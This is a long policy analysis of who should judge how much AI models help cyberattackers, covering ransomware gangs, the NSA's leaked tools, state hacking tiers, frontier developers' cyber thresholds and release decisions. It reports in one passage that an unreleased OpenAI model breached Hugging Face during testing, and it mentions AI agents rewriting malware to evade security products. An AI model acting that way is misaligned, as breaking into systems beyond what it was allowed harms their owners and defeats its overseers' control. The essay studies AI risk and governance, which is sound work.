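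Five days later, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). At least one attacker therefore had a working exploit. Ament and colleagues had shown that a free model could turn published fixes into exploits for about $1,000 each, so the cost of building one probably wasn't holding criminals back.

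Defenders deserve some of the credit. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Attackers also had to find a way to profit from the servers they reached. A web server may hold little that its owner would pay to recover, in which case the intruder still has to reach the rest of the network, find valuable data, copy it and negotiate.

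But five days of calm is too little to conclude much from. In Mandiant's 2024 cases, attackers who announced themselves typically did so after five days. A gang that exploited the flaws on 22 October and worked at that pace would have sent its ransom note on the 27th, one day after the reports of calm. WannaCry appeared about four weeks after the leak of the exploit it used. The calm is better evidence that there were no very fast attacks, like the 34-hour theft of login tokens by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates.

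Segal described a US company that agreed to pay a ransom in October. The criminals replied, "We are too busy currently," and promised to return when they had capacity. This is a single story from the head of a firm that sells incident response, but it is what one would expect if AI sped up break-ins while the same few people still handled negotiations.

Meanwhile, the victim had to wait longer for a way to recover. The shortage of responders also causes delays, because a company that can't find help takes longer to resume operations. The harm formula usually treats the damage from each successful attack as fixed, but if AI lets criminals attack faster than responders can clean up, harm per attack rises even when the attacks are no more skilful.

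These limits may not last, because negotiation is mostly writing messages, which models do well. Bob McArdle of the security company TrendAI predicts that ransomware techniques will change significantly within a year and that AI will make attacks more profitable (Coker, 2026, *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following "Stagnant" Few Years*). Collecting and laundering the money may be harder to automate, since the gang must find other criminals it can trust.

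### Do responders know criminals best?

Responders know the most about what happens inside a victim's network. They also learn of attacks that the police never hear about, because a company that hides an attack from the police may still hire responders to clean it up. In January 2023 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said that only about 20% of the Hive ransomware gang's victims had reported the attack to law enforcement. The FBI knew this because it had spent seven months inside Hive's systems. Bitdefender reports that more than half of the security professionals who experienced a breach in the past year say they were told to keep it confidential, even when the law required a report.

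Incident responders rarely see attackers fail, so they can overestimate how often attackers succeed. LockBit's records show that 194 affiliates joined, 119 negotiated with victims, and 80 apparently received a ransom. A responder or negotiator would have met only affiliates who got as far as a victim, and 67% of the 119 who negotiated succeeded. The police's figures cover everyone who joined, of whom 41% succeeded. AI could therefore multiply the number of successful affiliates by at most 1.5 on the responder's figures, but by up to 2.4 on the police's. Companies that monitor customers' computers do see many failed attacks, but they often can't tell who was behind them.

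Responders are also a poor source on the lower tier. Someone who loses $500 to a romance scam doesn't hire an incident response firm like Mandiant, and a small business may just wipe its computers and start again. Police hear from some of these victims, and researchers can read the forums where the scammers talk. So the claim that responders know criminals best applies only to the middle tier, and mainly to attacks that succeed.

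Even there, people who can see inside a gang have an advantage in judging AI uplift. Trellix learned from Black Basta's chats which tasks members had given to ChatGPT, and AI companies can see some of the same work in their account records. Responders usually have to infer it. Some of these sources also overlap. Guru and colleagues gave Verizon part of their analysis of banned Claude accounts for its 2026 report on data breaches, so agreement between Anthropic and Verizon on AI misuse may not be independent.

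Intelligence agencies also sometimes get inside criminal groups. In 2021 US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, disrupted the REvil ransomware gang by diverting traffic from its website. An agency that can do this may know more about one gang than any responder does. But it will choose gangs that threaten national security, and it has little reason to publish what it finds.

Police now have a chance to make a much better comparison. Bitdefender reports that on 30 September 2026 police took control of five central servers belonging to the KillSec ransomware gang. LockBit's records end in February 2024, before AI agents could do much of an attacker's work. If KillSec's records are as detailed, investigators could compare its affiliates with LockBit's by how many failed, at which stage, and how long the successful ones took. The comparison would be rough because KillSec is a different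 gang with different victims, but it would include the attackers who gave up, who are missing from almost every other source on criminal uplift.

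## What intelligence agencies know about state hackers

An intelligence agency that runs its own hackers can learn from its own records which attacks failed, without seizing a server. The records also cover how many people worked on each operation, how long they took, what they spent and which exploits they never used. Judging how much AI helps hackers requires a baseline built from these figures, and almost nobody else has them for the most capable attackers. An agency may also learn a rival's plans by intercepting messages or breaking into the rival's computers, but that knowledge is much less complete.

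| | The agency's own hackers | A rival's hackers |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, time and cost | Internal records | Estimates, unless spies obtain internal documents |
| Failed attempts | Logged | Visible only if the agency is watching the attacker or the target |
| Unused exploits | Full list | Mostly unknown |
| Plans | Known | Sometimes intercepted |
| Gain from AI | Measurable in a trial | Very hard to see from a victim's computer |

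An agency's own record can also mislead it about a rival. RAND cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and a remark by the FBI's director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. The figures aren't comparable, but they suggest that different things may limit the two countries' operations. A trial at an American agency might find, for example, that AI halves the specialist time each operation needs. If the agency is short of specialists, it could then run twice as many operations, but a rival with plenty of staff and a fixed list of targets might run no more than before.

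### How the NSA watched its rivals

The best public evidence of how an intelligence agency tracks foreign hackers comes from hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). An unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the tools in August 2016. They included scripts written by an NSA team named Territorial Dispute, and Hungarian researchers later analysed those scripts. The Intercept's *Leaked Files Show How the NSA Tracks Other Countries’ Hackers* (2018) reports that the NSA set up the team after hackers, believed to be Chinese, stole designs for the F-35 fighter in 2007.

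When NSA operators broke into a foreign computer, they used scripts to check whether another state's hackers were already there. By 2013 an NSA team was tracking at least 45 state hacking operations. Operators had written instructions to withdraw if they found certain files and to ask for help if they found others. The NSA also used the scripts to see what rivals were stealing and how.

The agency was sometimes years ahead of everyone else. In 2011 it seems to have been tracking tools used by Dark Hotel, a group believed to be South Korean, about three years before private researchers discovered the group. The Hungarians could firmly match only a handful of the 45 entries to known hackers. Sophos' *Shadow Broker leaked NSA files point to unknown APT group* reports that the files later led another researcher to a group that nobody outside the agency had described. This is good evidence that,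 in 2013 at least, one agency knew things about state hackers that private companies did not.

The NSA typically recognised each group by two to five signs, such as a file name or a piece of code that the group kept reusing. Midnight Blizzard's AI agents have since rewritten malware until security products no longer detected it. If other units rewrite their tools for every operation, these signs will no longer identify them. Agencies that rely on such signs and can't intercept a unit's messages may know less about the top tier in 2026 than they did in 2013.

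### How much of the top tier's baseline is public

The Shadow Brokers also gave outsiders a rare look at a top unit's hacking tools, though the tools were old and some no longer worked on updated systems. Schneier on Security's *Major NSA/Equation Group Leak* dates the theft to 2013 and describes the first release as mostly installation scripts, server settings and exploits for particular routers and firewalls. A larger release in April 2017 contained exploits for Windows, including one that attackers later used in WannaCry. Rapid7 (2017) found that this release contained no remaining zero-days, although one specialist had thought it did. Fixes already existed, including some issued a month earlier for four of the flaws.

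According to IBTimes UK's *New NSA Windows hacking tools leaked by Shadow Brokers*, Chaouki Bekrar, whose company Zerodium traded in zero-days, told a reporter that the leaked exploits would have sold for about $2 million. By RAND's figures, the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, so the exploits were worth about 0.05% of one year's budget. This comparison is crude because the leak included only part of the NSA's stock and a market price isn't the cost of development. But exploits would have to cost far more than Bekrar's estimate for free ones to save the United States much money. The country would gain more from being able to use more exploits.

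Rob Joyce, who then led the NSA's hacking unit, made a similar point in a public talk at a security conference in January 2016. He said that persistence and focus get state hackers into large networks without zero-days, and that his people tried to know a network better than those who had built it. This fits the view that state hackers are limited more by knowledge of their targets than by technical ability. But Joyce was a serving official with good reason to be selective, and he gave no success rates or costs from which to calculate uplift.

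Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, is the best-documented example of that patience. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, describes break-ins at American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The group had kept access to some networks for at least five years, and the agencies concluded that it wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis.

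Volt Typhoon could find zero-days, but it often got in with publicly available exploits for known flaws. Once inside, it rarely used malware. It used software already on the system and logged in with stolen accounts, which it may have avoided using outside office hours. Then it did little except return for fresh passwords. In one case it probably copied a network's account database from three servers over four years.

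Breaking in faster would barely help an operation like this. If AI cut the initial break-in from a month to a day, a five-year operation would be less than 2% shorter. AI could help more with keeping access to hundreds of networks for years, which requires someone to check each network and replace passwords that stop working. AI agents could do much of that work if they made few enough mistakes to stay hidden. CISA doesn't say how many people Volt Typhoon employed or how many organisations it failed to enter, so the size of the possible gain is unknown.

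Some operations stay hidden much longer. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) analyses a sabotage tool from 2005 that slightly altered the results of engineering and physics software. The tool spread partly by exploiting weak or default passwords, which needed little skill. The sabotage was far more specialised and relied on 101 rules for finding and altering program code.

The tool's name had appeared in the NSA files that the Shadow Brokers published, with the note to operators "nothing to see here". Its main component had been on VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, for nearly a decade, and almost no security product recognised it. Nobody has established what the target was, but SecurityWeek points to evidence that Iran used one of the affected programs in nuclear weapons work.

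The delay before the public learns of a top-tier operation can be very long:

| Operation | Existed by | Publicly described in | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast16 | 2005 | 2026 | About 21 years |
| Dark Hotel | 2007 | 2014 | About 7 years |
| Flame, a spying tool believed to be Israeli | 2007 | 2012 | About 5 years |
| Volt Typhoon | 2019 | 2023 | At least 4 years |

These are only the operations that somebody eventually found, so the typical delay is probably longer. A unit that started using a private AI model in 2025 might not appear in a public report until 2029, or even the 2040s. The AI-assisted Chinese and Russian campaigns became public much sooner because the hackers used a company's model and the company noticed. The lack of other public cases as of December 2026 is therefore almost no evidence about how much AI helps the top tier.

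RAND listed 38 ways to steal an AI model and asked experts which attackers could manage each. Eight were probably out of reach for crime syndicates and anyone weaker, but feasible for capable states. The experts disagreed sharply on the question that matters most here, which is whether states already had direct access to zero-days "at scale". The answer affects how much states gain from models that find zero-days, since these could remove a real shortage or just add to a plentiful supply.

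### The middle tier, seen through i-Soon and North Korea

More is public about the middle tier of state hacking. In February 2024 someone published internal documents from i-Soon, a Chinese company whose clients included the police, the state security ministry and the military, according to SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon*. SentinelOne initially left open whether the documents were authentic. Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China’s APT Menace* (2024) reports that experts who reviewed them believed them genuine, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports that Chinese police were investigating the leak.

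The documents include prices, which victims' records never do. A local government paid less than $15,000 for access to a private website of Vietnam's traffic police, according to the Star Tribune. Software for running disinformation campaigns and hacking accounts on X cost $100,000, and personal information behind social media accounts cost $278,000. Global Security Mag's *Unmasking I-Soon* describes a company that competed for low-value contracts and whose staff complained about their pay. The company still appears to have broken into at least 14 governments.

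A country with some of the world's best hackers was therefore also buying work at roughly the price of an OC2 operation. Calling China a top-tier attacker obscures this cheaper work, which affects who gains from AI. Suppose a $15,000 job costs i-Soon $12,000 in wages, and AI cuts that to $4,000. If its competitors have the same AI, they will underbid one another until the price falls to perhaps $5,000. i-Soon's profit per job then drops from $3,000 to $1,000, while the government gets three operations for the old price of one. AI makes the middle-tier company more productive, but the state that hires it gets most of the benefit.

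Private researchers already knew some of i-Soon's work under other names. Recorded Future's *Attributing I-SOON* links the company to the state-sponsored groups RedAlpha, RedHotel and POISON CARP. Researchers could study such groups' attacks from outside, but only the leak exposed the contractor's clients, prices and working conditions. A foreign intelligence agency could have obtained the same documents years earlier, and the public would have no way of knowing.

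Knowledge of North Korean hacking is similarly divided. Companies that trace cryptocurrency can follow the stolen money, private investigators learn how the thieves got in, and intelligence agencies are best placed to find out who gave the orders and how the state spent the proceeds. None of these sources alone would show whether AI made the thefts cheaper.

The amounts North Korea's hackers steal vary too much from year to year to show whether AI has given them a moderate gain. In February 2016, long before AI agents, they tried to take nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank and got away with $81 million. Chainalysis estimated the country's cryptocurrency thefts at about $660 million in 2023, $1.34 billion in 2024 and $2.02 billion in 2025. These totals rose each year while AI was improving, but about $1.5 billion of the 2025 total came from a single theft, from the exchange Bybit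 in February. Without it, the 2025 total would have been around $500 million, the lowest of the three years.

The amount stolen also doesn't measure effort. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. On those figures, it stole between $2.50 and $5 in 2025 for every dollar it spent. The ratio is very rough because the budget estimate is older and includes spending on spying. If AI had halved the cost of each theft without changing the amount stolen, people tracing the payments would have seen nothing unusual, but an agency with access to North Korea's accounts or staff lists might have noticed.

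### What private companies choose to publish

Private companies have also discovered a lot about state hackers, which qualifies the claim that intelligence agencies know them best. Kaspersky, a Russian company, exposed Flame and Dark Hotel. In March 2014 it examined a computer at a Middle Eastern research institute and found tools from six state-linked groups, believed to be American, British, Israeli, French, Russian-speaking and Spanish-speaking. Few intelligence agencies probably had a better view of the most capable state hackers at the time.

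But companies don't publish everything they find. For *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2021) collected 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018. Security companies wrote 629 of them, and independent research centres wrote the other 71. The researchers argue that companies publish mainly to attract customers, so they favour attacks with unusual methods, important victims and notorious attackers. Activists, journalists and charities, which the researchers call civil society, can rarely afford expensive protection, so the researchers predicted that attacks on them would be underreported.

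Only 82 of the 629 company reports (13%) discussed attacks on civil society, and 22 made them the main subject. When companies attributed one of these attacks to a state, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. The research centres attributed six campaigns to those three countries and 11 to other governments, including Mexico, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia.

The 13% doesn't prove bias by itself, because nobody knows what share of real attacks hits civil society. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay acknowledge that the research centres have the opposite bias, since many exist to help activists. The paper's case studies are more convincing. Companies published 57 reports on APT28, a Russian military intelligence group, and only 15 mentioned civil society. Yet when one company counted the targets of an APT28 phishing campaign, 36% were activists, journalists and similar groups, second only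 to the military at 41%. No company reported on a campaign against Tibetan activists that cost its operators about $1,000. In a third case, five reports on another group left out its attacks on Tibetans, although one listed a fake Tibetan news address among its technical evidence.

This bias makes the top tier look more skilled before AI than it was. Published cases overrepresent state hackers' cleverest work and underrepresent their simple phishing. Someone who learned about APT28 from these reports would think the group already did everything expertly and had little to gain from AI, but its routine operations may have had much more room to improve.

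Companies' preference for publishing novel cases could also distort any count of AI-assisted attacks. A company that publishes its first case of an AI-run break-in may not publish its fiftieth, so published cases could fall while real ones rise. The study ended in 2018, before AI-run break-ins, and it can't show how much activity by the most skilled attackers companies miss altogether. Companies like to expose elite spies, so gaps in their reporting on these spies probably come more from the spies' secrecy than from a lack of interest.

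A security company's nationality also affects its reporting. After the American company SentinelOne published its work on fast16, the Chinese company Antiy responded with *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, a title that presents the disclosure as a display of American strength. Companies in both countries have customers and governments to consider, so readers who rely on only one country's companies will get a lopsided list of attackers.

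### Agencies' blind spots and interests

Agencies also miss a lot. Volt Typhoon was inside some American networks for at least five years. When American agencies described the group in detail, they relied on their own incident response work at the victims and cited industry reporting. Much of the public evidence about one of the most important state operations of the period therefore came from methods that people who make the common argument associate with criminals.

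An agency may not even know what has happened to its own tools. Check Point Research's *A Deep Dive into DoubleFeature, Equation Group’s Post-Exploitation Dashboard* (2021) describes an exploit that the Chinese group APT31 was using by 2014. It was almost identical to one belonging to Equation Group, researchers' name for the NSA's hackers, and the Shadow Brokers didn't reveal the original until two years later. It isn't publicly known whether the NSA knew in 2014 that China had the exploit. If it didn't, it was underestimating China's abilities.

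Secrecy inside an agency limits what its staff know. Former officials told The Intercept that the operators who ran the Territorial Dispute scripts didn't know what most of them were looking for. One script detected Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, and only a small group knew about that operation. Someone may therefore spend years at the NSA without learning how its most advanced operations worked, let alone China's. People with intelligence experience vary widely in what they know, and an outsider can't ask them for the details.

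Outsiders can't check an agency's judgement about top-tier units, just as they can't check the NCSC's forecasts. Colleagues with clearance can object, but they may share the same sources and assumptions.

Agencies also want to use AI for their own hacking. Several news reports in 2026 described the NSA's work with Anthropic's Mythos models, but they differed on how far it went. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, says about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. Sizov (2026), in *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях*, a Ukrainian account of the same Financial Times story, adds that it was unclear whether the NSA was actively using Mythos in hacking operations. In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the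 agency had since lost access to one version.

By August the NSA had permission to use versions of Mythos experimentally, including to look for weak points in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian infrastructure, according to a Russian summary of a New York Times report (Antipov, 2026, *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic*). The Pentagon was trying to stop using Anthropic's products at the time, and a former senior official said giving up Mythos would be "unilateral disarmament".

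That is some evidence against the claim that the best hackers gain least. The NSA has some of the most capable hackers in the world, and it apparently wanted Mythos despite a political dispute with the company that makes it. Wanting to try a tool doesn't prove that it helps much, and the NSA also used Mythos to test American military networks. But people who thought the model added almost nothing probably wouldn't compare losing it to disarmament.

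An agency's own interests could bias its public judgements either way. Officials have a reason to stress what rivals will do with AI if they want a larger budget or continued access to a model, and a reason to say that AI adds little if they want to keep a useful method secret. Agencies have long faced a similar conflict over software flaws. De Tomas Colatin notes in *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)* that agencies are often unwilling to tell software makers about flaws they want to exploit.

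### What the old baseline can still predict

Models such as Mythos can now find zero-days themselves, which changes how useful an agency's experience is. It should still be valuable to know which targets a state cares about, how much risk it will accept and how many analysts it has to read stolen files, because a model that finds flaws doesn't directly change those things.

Experience of how state hackers use zero-days may go out of date much faster, because it comes from a time when zero-days were scarce. Suppose a unit used to get ten a year and could use each about five times before someone detected it. That gave it 50 uses a year, so it saved them for the most important targets and relied on phishing for the rest. If a model finds 200 a year, the unit has 1,000 uses and can use zero-days on targets it would previously have only phished. A veteran who says that state hackers "don't waste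 zero-days" on small companies would then be describing how they used to behave.

The baseline also changes, because software makers use the same models to find and fix flaws. Suppose a unit holds 100 zero-days. Over a year, software makers fix 40 of them and the unit uses its own model to find 60 new ones, leaving it with 120. That is only 20% more than it started with, but twice the 60 it would have had without its own AI. An agency that compared the unit with its past record would badly underestimate how much the unit now depends on AI.

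A 2026 test suggests that past experience can be a poor guide even to an agency's own computers. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that American intelligence agencies ran Mythos against their classified systems and that it found flaws within hours. The account comes from one unnamed official, who did not say that the model exploited the flaws. Human testers usually find flaws too, so Mythos's speed means little unless it is compared with theirs on the same systems. The agencies may well have the human testers' times from earlier tests. If so, they could measure the uplift, at least for finding flaws in systems they had given the model access to.

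## Whose expertise should decide an uplift judgement

An expert's knowledge is decisive when the answers the expert might plausibly give would lead to different decisions about a model. An intelligence agency can know more about state hackers than anyone else, but its answer makes no difference if the developer would release the model whether those hackers gained a little from it or a lot.

Murray and colleagues recommend using risk models to find the largest uncertainties and the places where more testing would help most. The largest uncertainties aren't always the ones most worth testing. An estimate could be wrong by a factor of 50 without it mattering, if even its highest value is acceptable, whereas an error of 20% can matter a great deal when the estimate is close to the limit.

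### A release decision with invented numbers

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, which it could not take back later. It will publish them only if the model adds no more than $1 billion a year of expected harm through any one tier of attackers. For each tier, the developer has only a range for the baseline and a range for the uplift:

added harm = harm without the model × (relative uplift − 1)

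| Tier | Harm per year without the model | Relative uplift | Added harm per year | Could exceed $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | $50–100 million | 2–5 | $50–400 million | No |
| Middle | $1–2 billion | 1.2–2 | $200 million–$2 billion | Yes |
| Top | $100–500 million | 1.1–2 | $10–500 million | No |

The added harm is least certain for the top tier, where the highest value is 50 times the lowest. But the developer would publish at either end of that range, so an intelligence agency would not change the decision by narrowing it. The middle tier's range crosses the limit, so the decision depends on the people who know established criminal groups.

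Incident responders and police might settle the matter alone. If they showed that these groups do $1 billion of harm a year, an uplift of 2 would add only another $1 billion, and the developer could publish. If the groups do $2 billion of harm a year, any uplift above 1.5 would exceed the limit, so the developer would also need someone to measure the uplift.

The calculation so far leaves out rare disasters. Suppose a disaster costs $100 billion. The model raises the yearly chance of one by up to 0.01 percentage points through the lower tier, by 0.01 to 0.2 points through the middle tier, and by 0.1 to 2 points through the top tier.

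| What counts towards the limit | Lower tier | Middle tier | Top tier | Could exceed $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harm only | $50–400 million | $200 million–$2 billion | $10–500 million | Middle |
| Ordinary harm and disasters | $50–410 million | $210 million–$2.2 billion | $110 million–$2.5 billion | Middle and top |
| Disasters only | Up to $10 million | $10–200 million | $100 million–$2 billion | Top |

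The attackers and the model are the same in every row. A developer that ignores disasters needs incident responders, one that counts only disasters needs intelligence agencies, and one that counts disasters and other harms needs both. So the dispute over whose judgement should carry more weight is partly about which harms matter, and neither group has special authority on that.

A decision can also depend on a question that nobody can answer. A developer that counts only disasters has to know whether the top tier's added chance is above or below one percentage point. If even the best-informed agency could only narrow it to between 0.5 and 1.5 points, the developer would still need a rule for what to do when in doubt.

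### Which attackers the thresholds cover

AI companies' cyber thresholds are the real counterpart of the $1 billion limit. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes an emerging consensus on two thresholds: AI that significantly helps people with little expertise, and AI that carries out whole attacks without people. But four of the six companies' thresholds it quotes (current in January 2026), including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, name no attacker.

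| Developer | Cyber threshold, in outline | Attacker named |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Removes bottlenecks to larger operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | None |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Builds zero-day exploits for many hardened systems, or runs new kinds of attack on hardened targets, without human help | None |
| Google | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None |
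| Anthropic | None in its main policy since February 2026 | – |

Two other companies, Amazon and Microsoft, do specify the kind of attacker they mean. Amazon's threshold refers to a "moderately skilled actor". Microsoft's highest level covers both a low-skilled person who gains a meaningful ability to exploit major flaws and a well-resourced expert who can carry out new strategies against hardened targets. Researchers could test the low-skilled case with volunteers, as RAND did, but testing the expert case would require knowing what such experts can already do, which for state hackers means asking an intelligence agency.

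AI evaluators are mostly the right people to judge whether a model meets OpenAI's thresholds, because the thresholds describe what a model can do, and evaluators can test that. But a model can reach the "High" level by automating the exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws, and incident responders know better than evaluators which flaws attackers use. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers also haven't agreed on what counts as good security practice, so two evaluators could disagree about whether a target was hardened.

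Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) specifies "low to medium resourced actors" in its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but doesn't specify the attacker in its threshold for hacking. To apply the hacking threshold, somebody has to estimate expected harm, so they need a baseline for every tier of attacker that could do severe damage. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, but when it decides whether to release a model that has reached the threshold, it may also consider what other public models can do. People who know how attackers worked before generative AI can help measure uplift, and people who compare models can help with the release decision.

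Google accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal a model with this ability. It still recommends security measures aimed mainly at insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, because it thinks automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage from a theft. An intelligence agency's knowledge of what a state would do with the stolen model might be decisive here, even though Google's threshold doesn't mention states.

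The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI, and one for automated research, but none for cyber offence. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which sorts models' capabilities into tiers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has risk tiers for cyber offence, and it includes a section on input from external experts.

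### OpenAI's decision in August 2026

OpenAI made a threshold decision on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level. It based this on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments.

Under a "cannot rule out" standard, the company will tighten its safeguards unless someone can show with confidence that the model lacks the ability. An expert who thinks the model probably lacks it therefore doesn't change the decision, and an intelligence agency that answers "we aren't sure" in effect supports tighter safeguards.

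The stricter option takes more computing power and delays training. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a "High" model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a "Critical" one needs them during development too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. The company estimates that its monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold.

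Human attackers were only part of the reason. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), another unreleased OpenAI model had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A spy who knows foreign hackers and a responder who knows ransomware groups both lack a baseline for judging a model that breaks into a company while being tested. OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework, so the experts it needs may change again.

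### The case for intelligence agencies

People who want intelligence agencies to lead can point out that only the agencies know what the most capable attackers can do without AI, and that these attackers could do the most damage in a single attack. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers' policies generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although these may be capable of the greatest harm. It suggests that such groups may get less immediate value from AI. If that is wrong, a developer relying on public sources might find out later than anyone else.

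The best reply is that agencies do know most about the top tier of attackers, but outsiders may be unable to use that knowledge. An agency might tell a developer that a model adds 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of disaster, and refuse to explain why. Even if that estimate were right, there would be about an 82% chance of ten years passing without an extra disaster, so experience would be slow to correct a wrong one. The developer would have to trust an organisation that may want to use the same model for its own hacking, and that can miss a group like Volt Typhoon for years.

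It would be better to give the agency a narrower role, in which the developer asks it only whether the added chance of disaster is above a stated limit. The developer could announce beforehand what it will do if the answer is yes, no or "we can't tell". Outside reviewers with security clearance could check the agency's reasoning. The agency would reveal very little, and it could not turn its knowledge of one tier into a general verdict on the model.

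### The case for incident responders

Criminals are already doing harm, and it leaves evidence such as recovery bills, ransom payments and case files. If responders estimate that a group breaks into 200 companies a year and the real number is 400, someone may notice within months. A developer can therefore correct a judgement about ransomware far more easily than one about sabotage by a state.

Harm that is easy to measure isn't necessarily the largest. A $100 billion disaster with a 1% yearly chance costs as much on average as $1 billion of crime every year, yet in 99 years out of 100 it produces no case files. A developer that relied only on incident responders would treat those 99 years as evidence that the danger was small.

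Responders learn what a model does for attackers only after attackers have used it, and by then a developer who published the weights cannot withdraw them. It is more useful to ask responders for the baseline, meaning how well attackers do without the model, because they can estimate that before the release. They seldom see the attackers who fail, so they should make the estimate with police who have seized gangs' records.

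### One tier for each kind of expert

Letting intelligence agencies judge state hackers and responders judge criminals works only if somebody can tell the two groups apart. According to CyberScoop, investigators have long treated sophisticated operations as a sign of a state. By that rule, they would have mistaken the two undergraduates whom Anthropic found using Claude to hunt for zero-days for state hackers, and given the case to an intelligence agency.

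Judging each tier of attackers separately can also allow too much harm in total. Suppose three groups of experts each find that a model would add $900 million of harm a year in their own tier. Each figure is below the $1 billion limit, so the developer publishes the model, which adds $2.7 billion of harm a year. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that whether to count uplift across a whole population of attackers or for one attacker at a time is still an open question.

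Counting the same losses twice is just as easy a mistake to make. Agencies and responders both investigate North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts, so both might include the same $2 billion a year in their baselines. The two groups might also measure uplift against different baselines.

The experts can meet these objections by using one list of attackers and one baseline date, and by making one person responsible for adding up the estimates. Groups that operate across tiers, such as contractors who hack for a state, would need a joint estimate. With those rules, dividing the work is better than letting either side make the whole judgement, because each can be wrong about the tier it sees least.

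### The case for AI evaluators

Knowledge of attackers goes out of date when models improve quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking challenges in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in early 2024 and half of them by late 2025. By then, one model had also completed tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience. A veteran who last studied attackers in 2024 may no longer know how many specialists an operation needs.

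Evaluators can also make the other experts unnecessary for some decisions. In the invented example, suppose the developer counts both ordinary harm and disasters, but a free model already provides 90% of the uplift. Publishing the new weights would then add at most $220 million a year through the middle tier and $250 million through the top tier. Both amounts are under the limit, so no plausible fact about attackers would change the decision. If the free model provided only half of the uplift, both tiers could exceed the limit again. The decision therefore depends on how the two models compare, and only evaluators can make that comparison.

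However, test scores don't measure how much harm a model will cause. Evaluators can find out whether a model can break into a network, but not how many criminals will try, whether they can turn a break-in into money, or which targets a government will order its hackers to attack. The UK AI Security Institute warns that its evaluations don't capture everything that determines real-world impact. Some of the missing facts, such as a state's list of targets, change more slowly than models do.

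Evaluators' expertise also matters less to an uplift judgement as models pass their tests. GPT-6.2 Astra finished every run on AISI's hardest range, so repeating that test would almost certainly give the same result. It is harder to predict how the model would perform on a network with a security team watching, or how many groups would use it if they could get it. A new test with active defenders could make evaluators' expertise decisive again on the first question, but answering the second takes knowledge of criminals.

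### Who takes part in official testing

In Britain, evaluators lead the public testing. AISI, a government organisation founded in 2023, had studied more than 30 advanced systems by the time of its trends report. Its methods include simulated networks, attempts by specialists to get past safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people. The NCSC provides intelligence expertise and reviewed the design of Zero Energy.

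Knowledge of real break-ins could reach AISI the same way, through the NCSC's incident team. A formal role for responders would go further, because they might then choose the starting points and defences before a test begins, and publish their objections if they thought the result misleading.

In the United States, intelligence agencies reportedly ran their own test of Mythos on classified systems. That puts the people who know the top tier of attackers best in charge of both the test and the evidence. The test is a good way to find out how exposed the agencies are, but it shows little about how much the model would help a ransomware group attack a school.

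Private responders can influence developers without taking part in any decision. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies draw on sources such as Mandiant's annual report when they work out how attackers might misuse a model. A published report can provide a baseline, but publishing it doesn't give responders a way to object when a company uses that baseline badly.

Companies could give responders a stronger role as outside reviewers, but some of the rules favour evaluators. Anthropic requires its external reviewers to have significant experience of evaluating AI models for dangerous capabilities, which a firm that only investigates break-ins may not have. It also excludes organisations with a financial interest in Anthropic and says reviewers should not depend entirely on AI companies for income. Under similar rules, Mandiant could hardly review Google's models, because Google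 owns it. However, Anthropic lets reviewers with different expertise cover different parts of a risk report, so a responder with some experience of AI testing could in principle judge a section on crime.

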